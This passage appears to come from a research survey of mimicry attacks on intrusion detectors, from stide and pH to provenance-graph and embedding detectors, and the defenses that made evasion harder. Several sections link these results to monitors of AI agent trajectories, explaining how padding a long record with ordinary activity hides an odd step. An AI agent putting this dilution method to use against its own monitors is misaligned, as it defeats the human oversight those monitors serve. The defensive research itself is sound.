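Tan and Maxion then looked for minimal foreign sequences in the New Mexico group's recordings of attacks on sendmail, a widely used mail program. Ten of the 11 attack records contained one that was two calls long. In the eleventh, the shortest was six calls long. The window therefore had to be six calls long only because of that record, and a window of two would have been enough for the other ten.

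Tan and Maxion also checked a rival explanation by Lee and Xiang, who had noticed that the next call in the sendmail data becomes almost perfectly predictable once about six earlier calls are known. Tan and Maxion found a similar pattern in completely random data, so it is little evidence of which window size a detector needs.

An operator can't calculate the right window length for stide in advance, because it depends on the foreign sequences in future attacks, which normal data doesn't contain. Tan and Maxion's preliminary results also suggested that an attacker could alter an attack so that it left either only normal sequences or only foreign ones too long for the window.

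They also caution that nobody had shown that the foreign sequences in the attack records came from the attacks rather than from something else that happened during recording. The sequence of six calls might be ordinary behavior that the training data missed, in which case stide's apparent success on that record was a false alarm.

Choosing a very long window for safety leads to many more false alarms. On the name server's data, Inoue and Somayaji's version of the full-sequence method raised about 9 false alarms a day with a window of six, 34 with a window of ten and more than 1,500 with a window of 32. Lookahead pairs, the method used in pH, raised about 0.3, 0.9 and 7 a day with the same windows. Lookahead pairs were much more practical, but they are also more permissive, so a mimic had more sequences to choose from.

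### When mimicry is possible

Wagner and Soto replaced the question of window length with a more general condition. Let A be the set of all records that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let M be the set of all records that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets have at least one member in common:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

The training data and the detector's rules completely determine A, the normal region, so an attacker with a copy of both can in principle work it out. M is larger than it looks because there are usually many ways to reach the same goal.

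The toy example shows how quickly M grows. The attack needs a followed at some point by f, and suppose that b, c, d and e are harmless to it. The number of records that achieve the goal with exactly j extra calls is

((j + 2)(j + 1) / 2) × 4ʲ

The first factor counts the possible positions of a and f, and the second counts the ways to fill the remaining places. There is 1 such record with no extra calls, 96 with two and 114,688 with six. With a window of three, stide accepts only abcf among the 96 and only the normal run itself among the 114,688. Its recall on a random sample of the longer variants would be almost exactly 1. But an attacker who can compute A doesn't pick variants at random and needs only one that stide accepts.

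In real detectors, ignored arguments enlarged the overlap between A and M. Stide and pH record which system call a program makes but not what it passes to the call, so opening a routine library file and opening the password file count as the same letter. An attack that has to open the password file therefore doesn't have to wait for a point at which the program normally opens that file, since a point at which it opens any file will do. Wagner and Soto knew of only one detector at the time that looked at arguments, and it covered only a small class of them. (Later detectors checked arguments or the chain of functions behind each call.)

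Harmless extra calls enlarged the overlap further. The toy example assumed that b, c, d and e did not interfere with the attacker's plan, and Wagner and Soto found that this holds for nearly every real system call. It holds because the detectors recorded each call a program made, but not whether it succeeded. A failed call changes nothing on the machine, but it looks the same in the record as a successful one. An attacker could therefore surround the calls that mattered with others that made the whole record look normal.

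Inoue and Somayaji describe the underlying cause in an earlier paper, *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006). A detector can't observe the full state of a computer's memory, registers and devices, so it observes a few features. Each pattern it treats as safe therefore matches many states of the machine, some of which may be unsafe. A mimicry attack reaches one of these unsafe states while producing a pattern the detector treats as safe.

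A computer can check whether A and M overlap. Stide uses only the last few calls to determine whether the next one is acceptable, so a finite-state machine, a simple model that moves between a fixed number of states, can represent A. Wagner and Soto represented M in the same way. Standard methods can then check whether any record belongs to both sets, which took less than a second in their experiments. Defenders can run the same check, and an empty overlap would prove that no record in M can pass undetected. But the proof would cover only the version of M that somebody wrote down, and an attacker may settle for a different route or a slightly different goal.

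### One exploit, one server, one detector

Wagner and Soto tested their condition on pH, the only working detector of this kind whose source code they could obtain. They chose a ready-made attack script more or less at random. The script exploited a flaw in a file-transfer (FTP) server, then opened a command shell with full control of the machine. To train pH, they ran hundreds of large file downloads on the server over two days. They confirmed that pH detected the original attack, then trained a new database that had never been exposed to the attack.

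The first search found no version of the attack that stayed within the database, no matter how many harmless calls their program added. It failed because three kinds of call in the script did not occur on any path through the normal data. With the attack defined that way, A and M did not overlap, and pH would have detected it.

Wagner and Soto then replaced the attack's interactive shell with a fixed action that would also give the attacker lasting control of the machine. Two of the three calls had served only to open the shell, and the third was unnecessary. The next search produced a sequence that the detector accepted. It was more than 130 calls long, and only eight of those calls carried out the attack. Once the software was ready, finding the sequence took a few hours of trying variations.

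To check the result, they ran the sequence through stide with the same stored database and got zero mismatches. Stide is stricter than pH, so pH should accept the sequence as well. With zero mismatches, the attack did not depend on the detector's tolerance for occasional mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not have caught it.

The training data probably didn't make the attacker's task unusually easy, either. It covered only two days of file downloads, a small part of what an FTP server does. Adding uploads, failed logins and other routine activity would have added sequences to the database, and a larger A can only increase the overlap with M. Wagner and Soto were surprised that such a distinctive attack could fit.

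The detector did constrain the attacker, however. Because the first search failed, the attacker had to give up the interactive shell and decide in advance what to do. That would be a much greater loss for someone who needs to look around a machine before acting than for someone with a single fixed aim.

Wagner and Soto list the limits of their experiment. They never built the sequence into a working exploit or ran it against a machine protected by pH. They had to modify the original attack, which they say made the example less convincing. They tested one script, one server program, one operating system in one configuration, and one detector. They didn't measure how much effort or skill an attacker would need, or how many software flaws would give an attacker enough control and enough room for code to run such a long sequence.

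They also assumed that an attacker could predict most of the database on the target machine. They argued that system software behaves much the same when its version and configuration are the same, so an attacker could study similar machines and use only the behavior common to all of them. This is plausible for a standard server, but they didn't test it. They said the experiment shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is.

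### A second team, with a different method

Wagner and Soto's result is supported by *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (Tan, Killourhy and Maxion, 2002), which had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier. It presented a systematic method for identifying a detector's weaknesses and altering common attacks to exploit them, so that the detector misses an attack in progress. The method built on the analysis in *Why 6?*, so it started from the detector's blind spots, whereas Wagner and Soto started from the overlap between two sets of records.

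Wagner and Soto describe this work as independent, call its experimental results compelling, and say its findings agree with their own. Inoue and Somayaji credit Tan and her co-authors with the first implementations of mimicry attacks on stide. Those implementations partly make up for the lack of a live test in Wagner and Soto's experiment, although both teams attacked the same small family of detectors. By 2006, two other groups had automated the construction of such attacks.

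### Getting in without being noticed

An attacker has to take control of a program before they can choose which system calls it makes. Wagner and Soto's sequence covers what the attacker does after taking control. They assumed that the attacker could take control without being detected, because overflowing a program's memory, a common way to do so, changes which instructions the program runs next but does not itself require a system call. They acknowledged that this assumption doesn't always hold.

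Later tests on four vulnerable Unix programs showed that mimicry can fail badly. Before taking over a program, an attacker often has to send it strange or malformed input. The program is still running its own code while it handles that input, and it may respond with calls that it rarely makes in normal use, which the attacker can't easily disguise. In all four attacks, this break-in phase caused mismatches in stide. Its share of the attack's total mismatches ranged from 8 percent for a network diagnostic tool to 73 percent for another version of the FTP server that Wagner and Soto had studied. Even a perfect disguise after the takeover would not have removed these mismatches.

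How much this helps the defender depends on how the detector combines mismatches. If it divides their number by the length of the whole record, an attacker can lower the rate by following a noisy break-in with a long stretch of matching calls. Averaging over an agent's trajectory hides an odd step in the same way. A count over recent calls is harder to dilute. Because pH's delay doubles with each recent mismatch, a cluster of them during the break-in can stall the program before the disguised phase begins. The attacker might avoid this by finding a different flaw to exploit, but that is much more work than changing what the attack does after the break-in.

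Attackers also can't use this kind of mimicry if they never gain control of the program's calls. Inoue and Somayaji reviewed the attacks tested in the first paper on the New Mexico detector and concluded that only one, a memory overflow in sendmail, could reasonably have used mimicry. Most of the others exploited features or mistakes already present in the software. In one, an attacker gave sendmail an option that made it deliver a message to the wrong place and overwrite a file of the attacker's choice. Sendmail's own code made every call, so the attacker could influence the order of the calls but couldn't choose it freely.

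Somayaji helped create both stide and pH, so he had a stake in the argument, but readers can easily check the observation against the attacks. He and Inoue accept that mimicry works but object to treating it as the main test of a detector. They argue that false alarms and the range of attacks a detector can catch matter at least as much, and that high false-alarm rates and the need for training did more than mimicry to keep anomaly detectors out of everyday use.

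## Did embeddings and distance measures resist mimicry better?

Stide and pH look for exact matches, while other anomaly detectors measure distance from normal, as semantic-similarity monitors do. These distance-based detectors caught undisguised attacks well, but they did little better than stide against attackers who knew how they worked. In one respect they did worse. Wagner and Soto had to change their attack to get it past exact matching, but later researchers evaded distance-based detectors by adding ordinary activity around an unchanged attack.

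### Matching a byte profile

An early example is PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), built to inspect the contents of network packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. A byte can take 256 values. During training, PAYL records how often each value occurs in normal traffic to a particular machine and service, and how much that frequency varies. It then scores a new packet by a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which measures each gap in units of normal variation:

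score = Σ |f̂(x) − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α)

Here f(x) is the normal frequency of byte x, f̂(x) is its frequency in the new packet, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the normal frequency, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose traffic contains only the characters a, b and c, with normal frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and σ + α is 0.1 for each. A packet with 10 percent a, 10 percent b and 80 percent c scores (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 0.1 = 12. A packet with the normal mix scores 0, regardless of the order of its characters or what they make the receiving computer do. Any mix close enough to normal counts as normal, so an attack passes if someone can write it in such a mix. Another version of PAYL counts pairs of neighboring bytes, which captures a little of the order.

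In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues tested both versions of PAYL on 15 days of web traffic to their department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, more than four million packets, and let the attacker study the last day. The attack exploited a flaw in Microsoft's media server software. As a baseline, they disguised it with CLET, a public tool that pads an attack to bring its byte frequencies closer to normal, and set PAYL's threshold to catch every attack disguised this way. They then re-encoded the attack so that its bytes followed the normal profile much more closely, and it evaded both versions of PAYL at all three packet lengths they tried.

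The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets to learn to imitate PAYL's single-byte profile, and 18 to 40 to imitate its byte-pair profile. PAYL needs far more data because it has to learn the whole range of normal traffic, while the attacker only has to match one point within it. Fogla and colleagues point out that, in theory, matching the statistics of a single normal packet would be enough, provided that packet doesn't itself raise an alarm.

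Lowering the threshold made the attack bigger but didn't stop it. When PAYL flagged one normal packet in 10,000, the disguised attack fitted into a single 1,460-byte packet. When it flagged one in ten, a rate no operator would accept, the attack needed two or three such packets. Shorter packets left less room for disguise. With 418-byte packets, the attack needed 12 or 17 at the strictest setting, depending on the version of PAYL, and some variants of the disguise failed.

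Fogla and colleagues concluded that the model that counted pairs was only marginally better at detecting attacks, although it took far more space to store. It gave disguised packets higher scores, but normal packets also varied more, so the threshold had to be higher too.

The experiment gave some advantages to the attacker, who controlled a machine that already exchanged traffic with the target and knew which detector was in use and how it learned, though not its exact threshold. The researchers tested only one attack, and only against the first version of PAYL. They expected a newer version to fail in the same way but didn't check. They acknowledged that other kinds of detectors, such as those that look for executable code in traffic, might still catch the attack. One defense they proposed was that PAYL could count pairs of bytes a randomly chosen distance apart and keep that distance secret,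 so that the attacker wouldn't know which statistics to match. They had only preliminary results for this idea.

Fogla and Lee (2006) then asked, in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, whether a computer could produce such disguises automatically. They showed that finding the best possible match to a traffic profile is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This gives the defender limited protection, because an attack only has to match the profile well enough to score below the threshold, and Fogla and Lee also showed that standard solvers can find near-optimal matches.

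### Graphs of what affected what

Byte frequencies capture little of what traffic does, so a richer representation might still resist mimicry where PAYL failed. Provenance graphs are much richer, recording which processes (running programs), files and network connections affected which others. Each of these is a node, and each edge is an event linking two of them, such as a process reading a file.

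Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020) expected the graph in *UNICORN* to resist mimicry better because it connects a cause with its effect even if weeks of other activity lie between them. Detectors of system calls typically inspect short sequences, which lack the history behind each call.

Wang, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *You Are What You Do*, illustrate the advantage with Microsoft Word. Word normally reads and writes documents, and an email program may then read what it wrote. In a real attack, a booby-trapped document made Word start a command shell, which started a scripting tool, which downloaded more code. All of these programs are legitimate and would be on a list of approved software, but the chain from Word to the download is clearly abnormal.

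Detectors that work on provenance graphs are the closest published precedent for semantic-similarity monitors. They compress a structured record of actions into fixed-length vectors and measure how far those vectors are from normal examples. Three of these detectors are most relevant here.

**StreamSpot**, by Manzoor, Momeni and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Memory-efficient Anomaly Detection in Streaming Heterogeneous Graphs*, describes the surroundings of each node with a short string that lists the types of the nearby nodes and events. It counts how often each string occurs and compares graphs by the cosine similarity of their counts. Because new strings keep appearing, it compresses the counts into a sketch, a list of +1 and −1 values whose length never changes. Each value records the side of a random dividing plane on which the graph's count vector falls. If the angle between the count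 vectors of two graphs is θ, their sketches should agree on about this share of the values:

1 − θ/π

StreamSpot represents each graph as a list of values computed from its string counts. Graphs with identical counts agree on every value, and graphs with no strings in common agree on about half. StreamSpot groups normal graphs into clusters and scores a new graph by its distance from the nearest cluster center. It reached more than 95 percent accuracy on simulated attacks, none of which were designed to evade detection. Manzoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that malicious activity differs enough from normal activity to stand out.

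**Unicorn**, the detector by Han and colleagues, summarizes everything a machine has done since it started up. It counts local patterns in the graph, converts the counts into a fixed-size sketch and compares their proportions with those in normal runs. It also learns how a system moves between phases, such as starting up and serving requests. The model doesn't change after training, so an attacker can't gradually train it to accept malicious behavior.

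**ProvDetector**, by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to the monitors that embed an agent's steps as text. It checks one process at a time. From the process's graph, it picks the 20 rarest paths, which are chains of events in which each leads to the next. It writes each path as a sentence, with processes and files as nouns and events as verbs, so a sentence might begin with Word writing a text file and the email program reading it. A text-embedding model turns each sentence into a point defined by 100 numbers. The local outlier factor method checks whether that point lies in a sparser area than its neighbors, which suits a program with several routine jobs. If enough of the 20 paths are outliers, ProvDetector flags the process.

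Wang and colleagues collected normal data from 306 office computers over three months, and obtained attack data by running 1,150 pieces of malware on an isolated test machine. They removed traces of the test machine from the data so that their detector, ProvDetector, couldn't use them to identify attacks. ProvDetector had an average F1 of 0.974 across 23 programs.

Looking only at rare paths made sense. In a plot of the embeddings, most paths from hijacked copies of Word were mixed in with normal ones, because a hijacked program keeps running its usual tasks. A vector for the whole graph would mostly represent those tasks.

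They also considered mimicry. An attacker would have to change about five nodes in a typical path to make it resemble a normal one, which they believed would be much harder than fooling a detector that examines a single process. They left testing this to later work.

### Every attack got through

Goyal, Han and colleagues tested this three years later in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), whose title parodies that of the ProvDetector paper. Two of the four authors had helped design Unicorn, so they had no obvious interest in making such detectors look bad.

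They attacked StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and a graph autoencoder. Pagoda scores paths by how many of their events are unfamiliar. They built the autoencoder themselves, modeling it on a system for checking software installations. They also had to rebuild ProvDetector and Pagoda, after long exchanges with the original designers.

The attacker in this study could add activity but not remove any, could act only through processes they already controlled, and could not tamper with the log. The steps of the original attack stayed in the graph unchanged.

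Goyal and colleagues used two datasets. The StreamSpot dataset contains 100 recordings each of five harmless activities, such as watching videos and checking email, and 100 recordings of one attack through a web browser. The detectors trained only on visits to a news site, which should have given them an unusually narrow model of normal behavior. The other dataset, from the US defense research agency DARPA, records the varied activity of a whole system while a professional red team tried to break in. The researchers used one successful intrusion from it.

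At their usual settings, the detectors StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector each caught all 100 undisguised attacks in the StreamSpot dataset. Unicorn also flagged 7 percent of harmless graphs, while the other two flagged none. When the researchers added enough ordinary activity, every attack in both datasets evaded every detector they tried on it.

The more than 100 attack graphs come from only two attacks, one of which was recorded 100 times. The study tested Pagoda and the autoencoder only on the repeated attack. It therefore shows that several designs share the weakness, but provides little evidence of how many kinds of attack can exploit it.

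### How much activity it took

Goyal and colleagues counted the edges they had to add for each disguise, and also reported that count as a share of the average normal graph in the same dataset.

| Detector | StreamSpot dataset | DARPA dataset |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 edges for the first evasions (85%), 300,000 for all | 80,000 edges (1.5%) |
| Unicorn | 40,000 edges (13.6%) | 80,000 edges (1.6%) |
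| ProvDetector | 9,000 edges (3%) | 10,000 edges (0.2%) |

The attack graphs in the StreamSpot dataset averaged only 28,000 edges, so evading StreamSpot took about nine times as much activity as the attack itself. Normal graphs averaged 295,000 edges, and the additions brought the attack up to roughly that number, so a simple count of events would not have revealed the attack.

The 85 percent figure also overstates what a careful attacker would need. When the researchers added edges in the normal proportions of different activities, 40,000 were enough to evade StreamSpot as well. An attack of 28,000 edges would then still make up about two fifths of the disguised graph.

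Much of the drop from 85 to 1.5 percent comes from the size of the DARPA data, where normal activity amounted to about 4.8 million edges. Goyal and colleagues attribute the drop to more varied normal activity, because a detector trained on one browsing habit can draw a tight boundary, while one trained on everything a system does has to draw a loose one. The number of edges the attacker had to add supports this only in part. It fell to about a third for StreamSpot, but doubled for Unicorn and barely changed for ProvDetector. The two datasets also contain different attacks. The percentages do show how easily the additions could go unnoticed, since 80,000 extra events hardly stand out among millions.

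### Why ordinary activity outweighs an attack

Padding can lower stide's mismatch rate but can't remove a mismatch. A detector that compresses a whole graph into one vector lacks this advantage, because everything in the graph contributes to the same fixed set of numbers.

The same dilution hides an odd step in a long agent trajectory, except that here the attacker controls how long the record gets.

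Comparing proportions, as Unicorn does, doesn't help. Unicorn's sketches approximate the Jaccard similarity of two graphs. If p and q are the shares of each pattern in the two graphs, it equals

J = Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q)

Suppose a share s of a graph consists of foreign patterns, which never occur in normal activity, while the rest follows the normal proportions exactly. The graph's similarity to normal is then (1 − s) / (1 + s), which is 0.33 when half the graph is foreign, 0.82 when a tenth is and 0.98 when a hundredth is. Adding normal activity raises the similarity without removing any foreign patterns, because normalization makes them count for less as the graph grows.

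The full graph contains evidence against this disguise, because everything the attacker adds descends from the break-in and an investigator could follow the edges back to it. But the detectors cut the graph into small pieces before they embed it. Unicorn's pieces reach three steps from a node, and ProvDetector's paths have at most ten steps. If the attacker adds ordinary activity farther than this from the break-in, it looks identical to real ordinary activity. Han and colleagues favored provenance graphs because they preserve history, but cutting up and embedding the graph discards much of that history before any vectors are compared.

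ProvDetector avoids dilution by examining only the rarest paths, yet it took the fewest additions to evade. It uses one measure to choose 20 paths and another to judge them, so a path can be rare enough to be chosen but familiar enough to pass. Adding such paths can fill the 20 places and keep the attack's own paths from being judged. Goyal and colleagues expect evasion to take the same number of additions even for a graph that covers months of activity, because the number of places is fixed.

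Under Wagner and Soto's condition, some record must both achieve the attacker's goal and pass the detector. Goyal and colleagues predicted that, for detectors that add up or normalize patterns, such a record always exists if the attacker can keep adding activity. They didn't prove this, but nothing in their tests contradicted it.

### What the attacker had to know

Most of these experiments assumed that the attacker could read the system's logs and so knew what data the detector had learned from. Goyal and colleagues argue that intruders often gain this access. But reading logs usually requires administrator rights, which intruders may not yet have when they need to mimic normal behavior.

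Goyal and colleagues therefore ran a live test with and without access to the logs. They trained the detectors on a browser visiting two websites, then carried out a real intrusion through that browser. An attacker who had read the logs evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector. An attacker who knew only that the browser was running, and had to guess what normal browsing looked like, still evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn completely. ProvDetector raised no alarm in that case, and none of the 20 paths it selected belonged to the attack, but some came from the attacker's harmless browsing. They count this as a partial success. An analyst who reviewed those paths would have found odd but innocent-looking web visits.

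The attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact settings either. The researchers changed one important setting in each of the three detectors, trying 12 alternatives in all, and reused the disguises they had made for the original settings. In 11 cases every disguised attack got through, although some of those settings ruined the detector's ability to catch undisguised attacks. In the other case, ProvDetector used paths of up to 20 steps instead of 10, and it caught 14 percent of the disguised attacks and flagged 8 percent of harmless graphs. This fits the explanation about lost history, since longer paths keep more of it.

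Knowing the type of detector mattered more. A disguise made for StreamSpot's simple counts failed against Unicorn and ProvDetector. One made for Unicorn also worked on StreamSpot but not on ProvDetector, and one made for ProvDetector worked on nothing else. Running all three detectors together made evasion harder but did not prevent it. When the researchers tested this on the DARPA intrusion, their first combination of disguises set off StreamSpot and Unicorn, but another combination evaded all three.

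An attacker with no insight into the design fared much worse. Goyal and colleagues tested StreamSpot against RL-S2V, a general program that learns by trial and error to fool graph classifiers. It never succeeded, despite running for seven days in each of several configurations, whereas their own method produced an attempt in under two seconds. This failure offers defenders little reassurance, because RL-S2V's designers had tested it on single-edge changes and doubted that it would cope with this task. It also needed so much memory at the required scale that Goyal and colleagues had to scale it down, and it completed only 604 rounds of training.

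Other researchers had some success with less knowledge of the detector. *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023) mostly assumed an attacker who could not look inside the detector. Its attacks imitated common system programs and reduced detection rates by up to 59 percent.

Goyal and colleagues suspected that detectors that judge smaller parts of a graph would resist their attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reran the attack and reports that detectors scoring single nodes or edges were largely unaffected, but the test did not include an attack tailored to those detectors.

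## Which changes to intrusion detectors made mimicry harder?

Mimicry succeeded against Stide and pH because they recorded so little about each system call that harmful and harmless calls looked the same. It also succeeded against whole-graph detectors, which combined an attack with all the activity around it. Later designs record more about each action or judge smaller pieces of behavior. In Wagner and Soto's terms, each change removes some records from A, the set that the detector accepts. A change defeats mimicry only if no record left in A achieves the attacker's goal.

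Several of these changes made mimicry harder, but researchers later evaded call-stack checks and detectors that evaluate single nodes. The evidence is weakest for the newest designs because their designers didn't test them against tailored attacks.

### System-call arguments

In 2006, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, described a detector that ignores the order of calls and examines their arguments instead. It learns a separate profile for each kind of call that a program makes, using up to four models. They cover the length of a text argument, how evenly its characters are distributed, its structure, and whether a value belongs to a small known set. (The last model suits settings such as user numbers.)

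The length model gives an argument of length l, if it is longer than the average μ, the probability

p = σ² / (l − μ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of normal lengths. If normal file names average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 10, a name of 120 characters gets 10²/100², or 0.01. Padding hid attacks from other detectors, but here it backfires, since a longer argument only lowers the probability.

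The structure model replaces letters and digits with broad classes and merges repeats, so "/etc/passwd" becomes slash, lowercase, slash, lowercase. A file name full of binary code stands out, but "/var/report" has the same structure as "/etc/passwd", so this model can't tell them apart. Because of this tolerance, the detector raised no alarms on a test server when programs opened new files, but an attacker could also get past this model by using file names that look ordinary.

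Mutz and colleagues tested the detector on recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1999 to evaluate intrusion detectors. The detector caught all 25 attacks that overflowed a program's memory and raised 39 false alarms. A method that matches call sequences, as stide does, missed 3 attacks and raised 208 false alarms, and a nearest-neighbor method missed 2 and raised 179. But the test favored the new detector, because its designers had chosen their models after studying how known attacks appear in arguments, and they excluded from the test attacks that produce no unusual calls, such as those that exploit an administrator's mistake.

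Mutz and colleagues also ran the FTP exploit that Wagner and Soto had used as their starting point. The detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because they contained binary data unlike anything in training. Most of those calls were the exploit's repeated probes of the server for settings that would work, but the attack needs at least one of them. Mutz and colleagues argue that Wagner and Soto's disguise wouldn't have removed these alarms, because the detector scores each call separately and adding calls around it doesn't change its score.

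The argument is sound, but the test did not include the disguised attack, and almost all the alarms came from the break-in, which Wagner and Soto had assumed would go unnoticed. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the calls after the break-in, which do the damage, would stand out.

Checking arguments took little computation. On a test machine making about 3,000 calls a second, it raised processor load from about 40 to 58 percent. A file server running at its network's limit made only 210 calls a second, and its users noticed no delay.

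Mutz and colleagues concede that an attack passes if its arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones. They suggest running their detector alongside one that checks sequences. An attack would then have to stay within what both detectors accept as normal, which is a narrower range than either accepts alone.

### Call stacks

When one function in a program calls another, the program stores a return address, which marks where in the code to resume afterward. These addresses accumulate on the call stack, so when the program makes a system call, the stack lists the chain of functions that led to it.

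A server might open files in two places, when it loads its settings and when it serves a download. Stide records the same system call in both cases, so an attacker can imitate loading settings up to that call and serving a download after it. This sequence is an impossible path if the program's code never connects the two. A detector that also records the call stack treats the two calls as different events and rejects the path.

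Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (2004), measured how much this helps. They trained detectors on four FTP and web server setups, using between four and nine million system calls for each. For every version of the detector, they searched exhaustively for the shortest accepted record that would add a hidden administrator account. On one Apache web server setup, an attacker needed 28 calls to evade a detector that recorded the stack but tracked only the latest call. When the detector tracked two or more calls, no accepted record could add the account.

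That is the empty overlap Wagner and Soto described, though only for one goal on one server. Gao and colleagues claim only that the settings they recommend in general make mimicry difficult. This is partly because an attacker who forges return addresses must fit them inside the attack. For one FTP server, they took up a few kilobytes in some configurations, and a software flaw often gives an attacker less room than that.

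Reading the stack at every call lengthened a large compilation job from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, or just under 6 percent. The number of added false alarms is unknown, because Gao and colleagues assumed that the training data contained all normal behavior. Real training data omits some normal behavior, so a detector that accepts fewer records can only raise more false alarms.

The first strong reply came from the same paper, in which Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge the stack without being noticed. Earlier work had largely dismissed this possibility. They demonstrated the attack on a small test program, and one of the detectors they evaded was implemented by the researchers who had proposed checking the stack. As a defense, they suggested randomizing where functions sit in memory, though this isn't foolproof because an attacker's code inside the program could look up the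 new addresses.

A year later, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues showed in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* that an attacker can make each call of a legitimate sequence from the correct place in the program, which reduces the problem to ordinary mimicry. They exploited three vulnerable programs without setting off the most advanced monitors of the time, then analyzed three real applications and found that the approach applied more widely.

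Call-stack checks still have some value. The forged addresses must describe a path that the detector accepts, so a mimic still can't use impossible paths. Gao and colleagues had assumed in their search that the attacker could forge every address, and they still found no attack that evaded detection on that Apache setup. The attacks did rule out the stronger hope that injected code could never present a believable stack.

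### Relations between arguments

A detector that judges each argument separately can miss a harmful combination of normal values. A backup program might normally read from the payroll folder and write to both a private archive and a public website. Copying payroll files to the website would then combine a normal source with a normal destination.

Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar (2006), in *Dataflow Anomaly Detection*, made mimicry harder with a method that learns relations between the arguments of different system calls. For example, a program might always write to the folder it read from, or always open a file named in an earlier request. The method works on top of a detector that checks the order of calls.

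Such relations sharply reduce the attacker's choices. If a program reads from 100 normal folders and writes to the same 100, a detector that checks each argument separately accepts all 10,000 pairs. If the detector has learned that the two folders must match, it accepts only 100.

The main weakness is that relations between names and connections don't restrict what a program sends. A hijacked mail program could send a stolen document to the server it always uses without breaking any relation. The detector can also learn relations that hold in the training data only by coincidence, and it will raise a false alarm the first time a legitimate task breaks one. These false alarms are likely to become more frequent as the detector learns more relations.

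### Comparing two programs given the same input

All the detectors described so far compare a program's behavior with a stored record of its past, so a mimic can copy anything the program has done before. Behavioral distance, which Gao, Reiter and Song proposed in 2005, restricts what a mimic can copy by comparing two different programs that do the same job, such as web servers from two suppliers, as they handle the same request. The detector has learned which system calls in one program usually accompany which calls in the other, and it raises an alarm when the calls don't match that pattern.

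Suppose a page request normally makes the first server produce the calls ab and the second server produce xy, while an upload produces cd and zw. An attacker sends a page request that exploits a flaw in the first server and makes it produce cd. Stide would accept cd because it is normal for uploads. But the second server, which doesn't have the flaw, still produces xy, and the mismatch between cd and xy reveals the attack. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to achieve their goal with the calls that their request normally produces.

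The defense requires the operator to run a second program that handles every request again. It also depends on the two programs failing differently. If both have the same flaw, or an attack abuses a feature that both offer, they may misbehave in corresponding ways and the distance between them stays small. The detector must also tolerate some distance, because two different programs never correspond perfectly, and a mimic can work within that tolerance.

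### Judging single nodes and edges

The 2023 attacks on provenance detectors worked mainly by diluting the attack with extra activity. A detector that scores each node separately avoids this, because activity elsewhere in the graph doesn't change the score of the process that carries out the attack. Edge-level detectors apply the same idea to single events. They predict what kind of event should link two nodes and treat a large prediction error as suspicious.

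ProvFusion, the detector from *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, combines both approaches and gives each node three scores. The first measures how unusual the node's text is, for example its file path or command line. The second scores its position in the graph, using only the types of nodes and events around it. The third measures how badly ProvFusion predicted the events that link the node to its neighbors. Seven rules combine these scores in different ways, and ProvFusion flags a node when at least four of the rules flag it.

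On CADETS, a set of recordings from a DARPA exercise, ProvFusion found 24 of 68 malicious nodes with one false alarm. MAGIC, which works on nodes, found 22 but raised about 16,500 false alarms. Velox, which works on edges, found nine, with one false alarm. ProvFusion processed the largest dataset, which had about three million nodes to judge, in about 11 minutes on one graphics processor, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

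The voting that keeps ProvFusion's false alarms low may also let an attacker evade detection while looking unusual in one respect. ProvFusion missed one of 17 attacks, in which one node scored 0.994 out of 1 for its position in the graph but only about 0.4 for its text and its events. ProvFusion also discards the order and timing of events between two nodes, so it may miss an attack that is unusual only in its sequence, the kind stide was built to catch.

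To test ProvFusion against mimicry, its designers reran the 2023 attack with increasing amounts of added activity.

| Added edges | Malicious nodes found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 | 43% |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 | 39% |

The ProvFusion paper doesn't name the dataset for the attacked runs. The first row of its results table is the ordinary result on CADETS, the only dataset where ProvFusion normally finds 24 malicious nodes. The paper states that ProvFusion still identified every malicious node it had found before, but its figures show that it missed two of them.

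Losing two of 24 is a small effect compared with the complete evasion of whole-graph detectors. The false alarms matter more, because most of the alarms an analyst received would now be wrong. Some of these false alarms may still be useful. The designers think the added edges looked out of place locally. If so, the alarms would lead an analyst toward the attacker's camouflage.

However, the ProvFusion test added only up to 5,000 edges, while the 2023 disguises needed 10,000 to 80,000 on DARPA data. The number of detected nodes was still falling when the test stopped.

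### Root causes and identities

Goyal, Wang and Bates, three of the four researchers behind the 2023 attacks, tried to restore the history that whole-graph detectors lose. Their 2024 detector, R-CAID, builds root-cause analysis, which traces events back to their origins, into its embeddings. If a hijacked browser starts a series of harmless-looking programs, each program's embedding reflects its connection to the website where the attack began. The attacker can no longer hide that connection by placing ordinary activity many steps away from the break-in.

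Root causes are less informative when malicious and normal activity share one. A web server may handle thousands of requests a day, and unless the log separates them, an attacker's commands have the same root cause as everyone else's. There is also little independent evidence about R-CAID. The papers on ProvFusion and MirGuard, another recent detector, both left R-CAID out of their comparisons because its code wasn't fully available.

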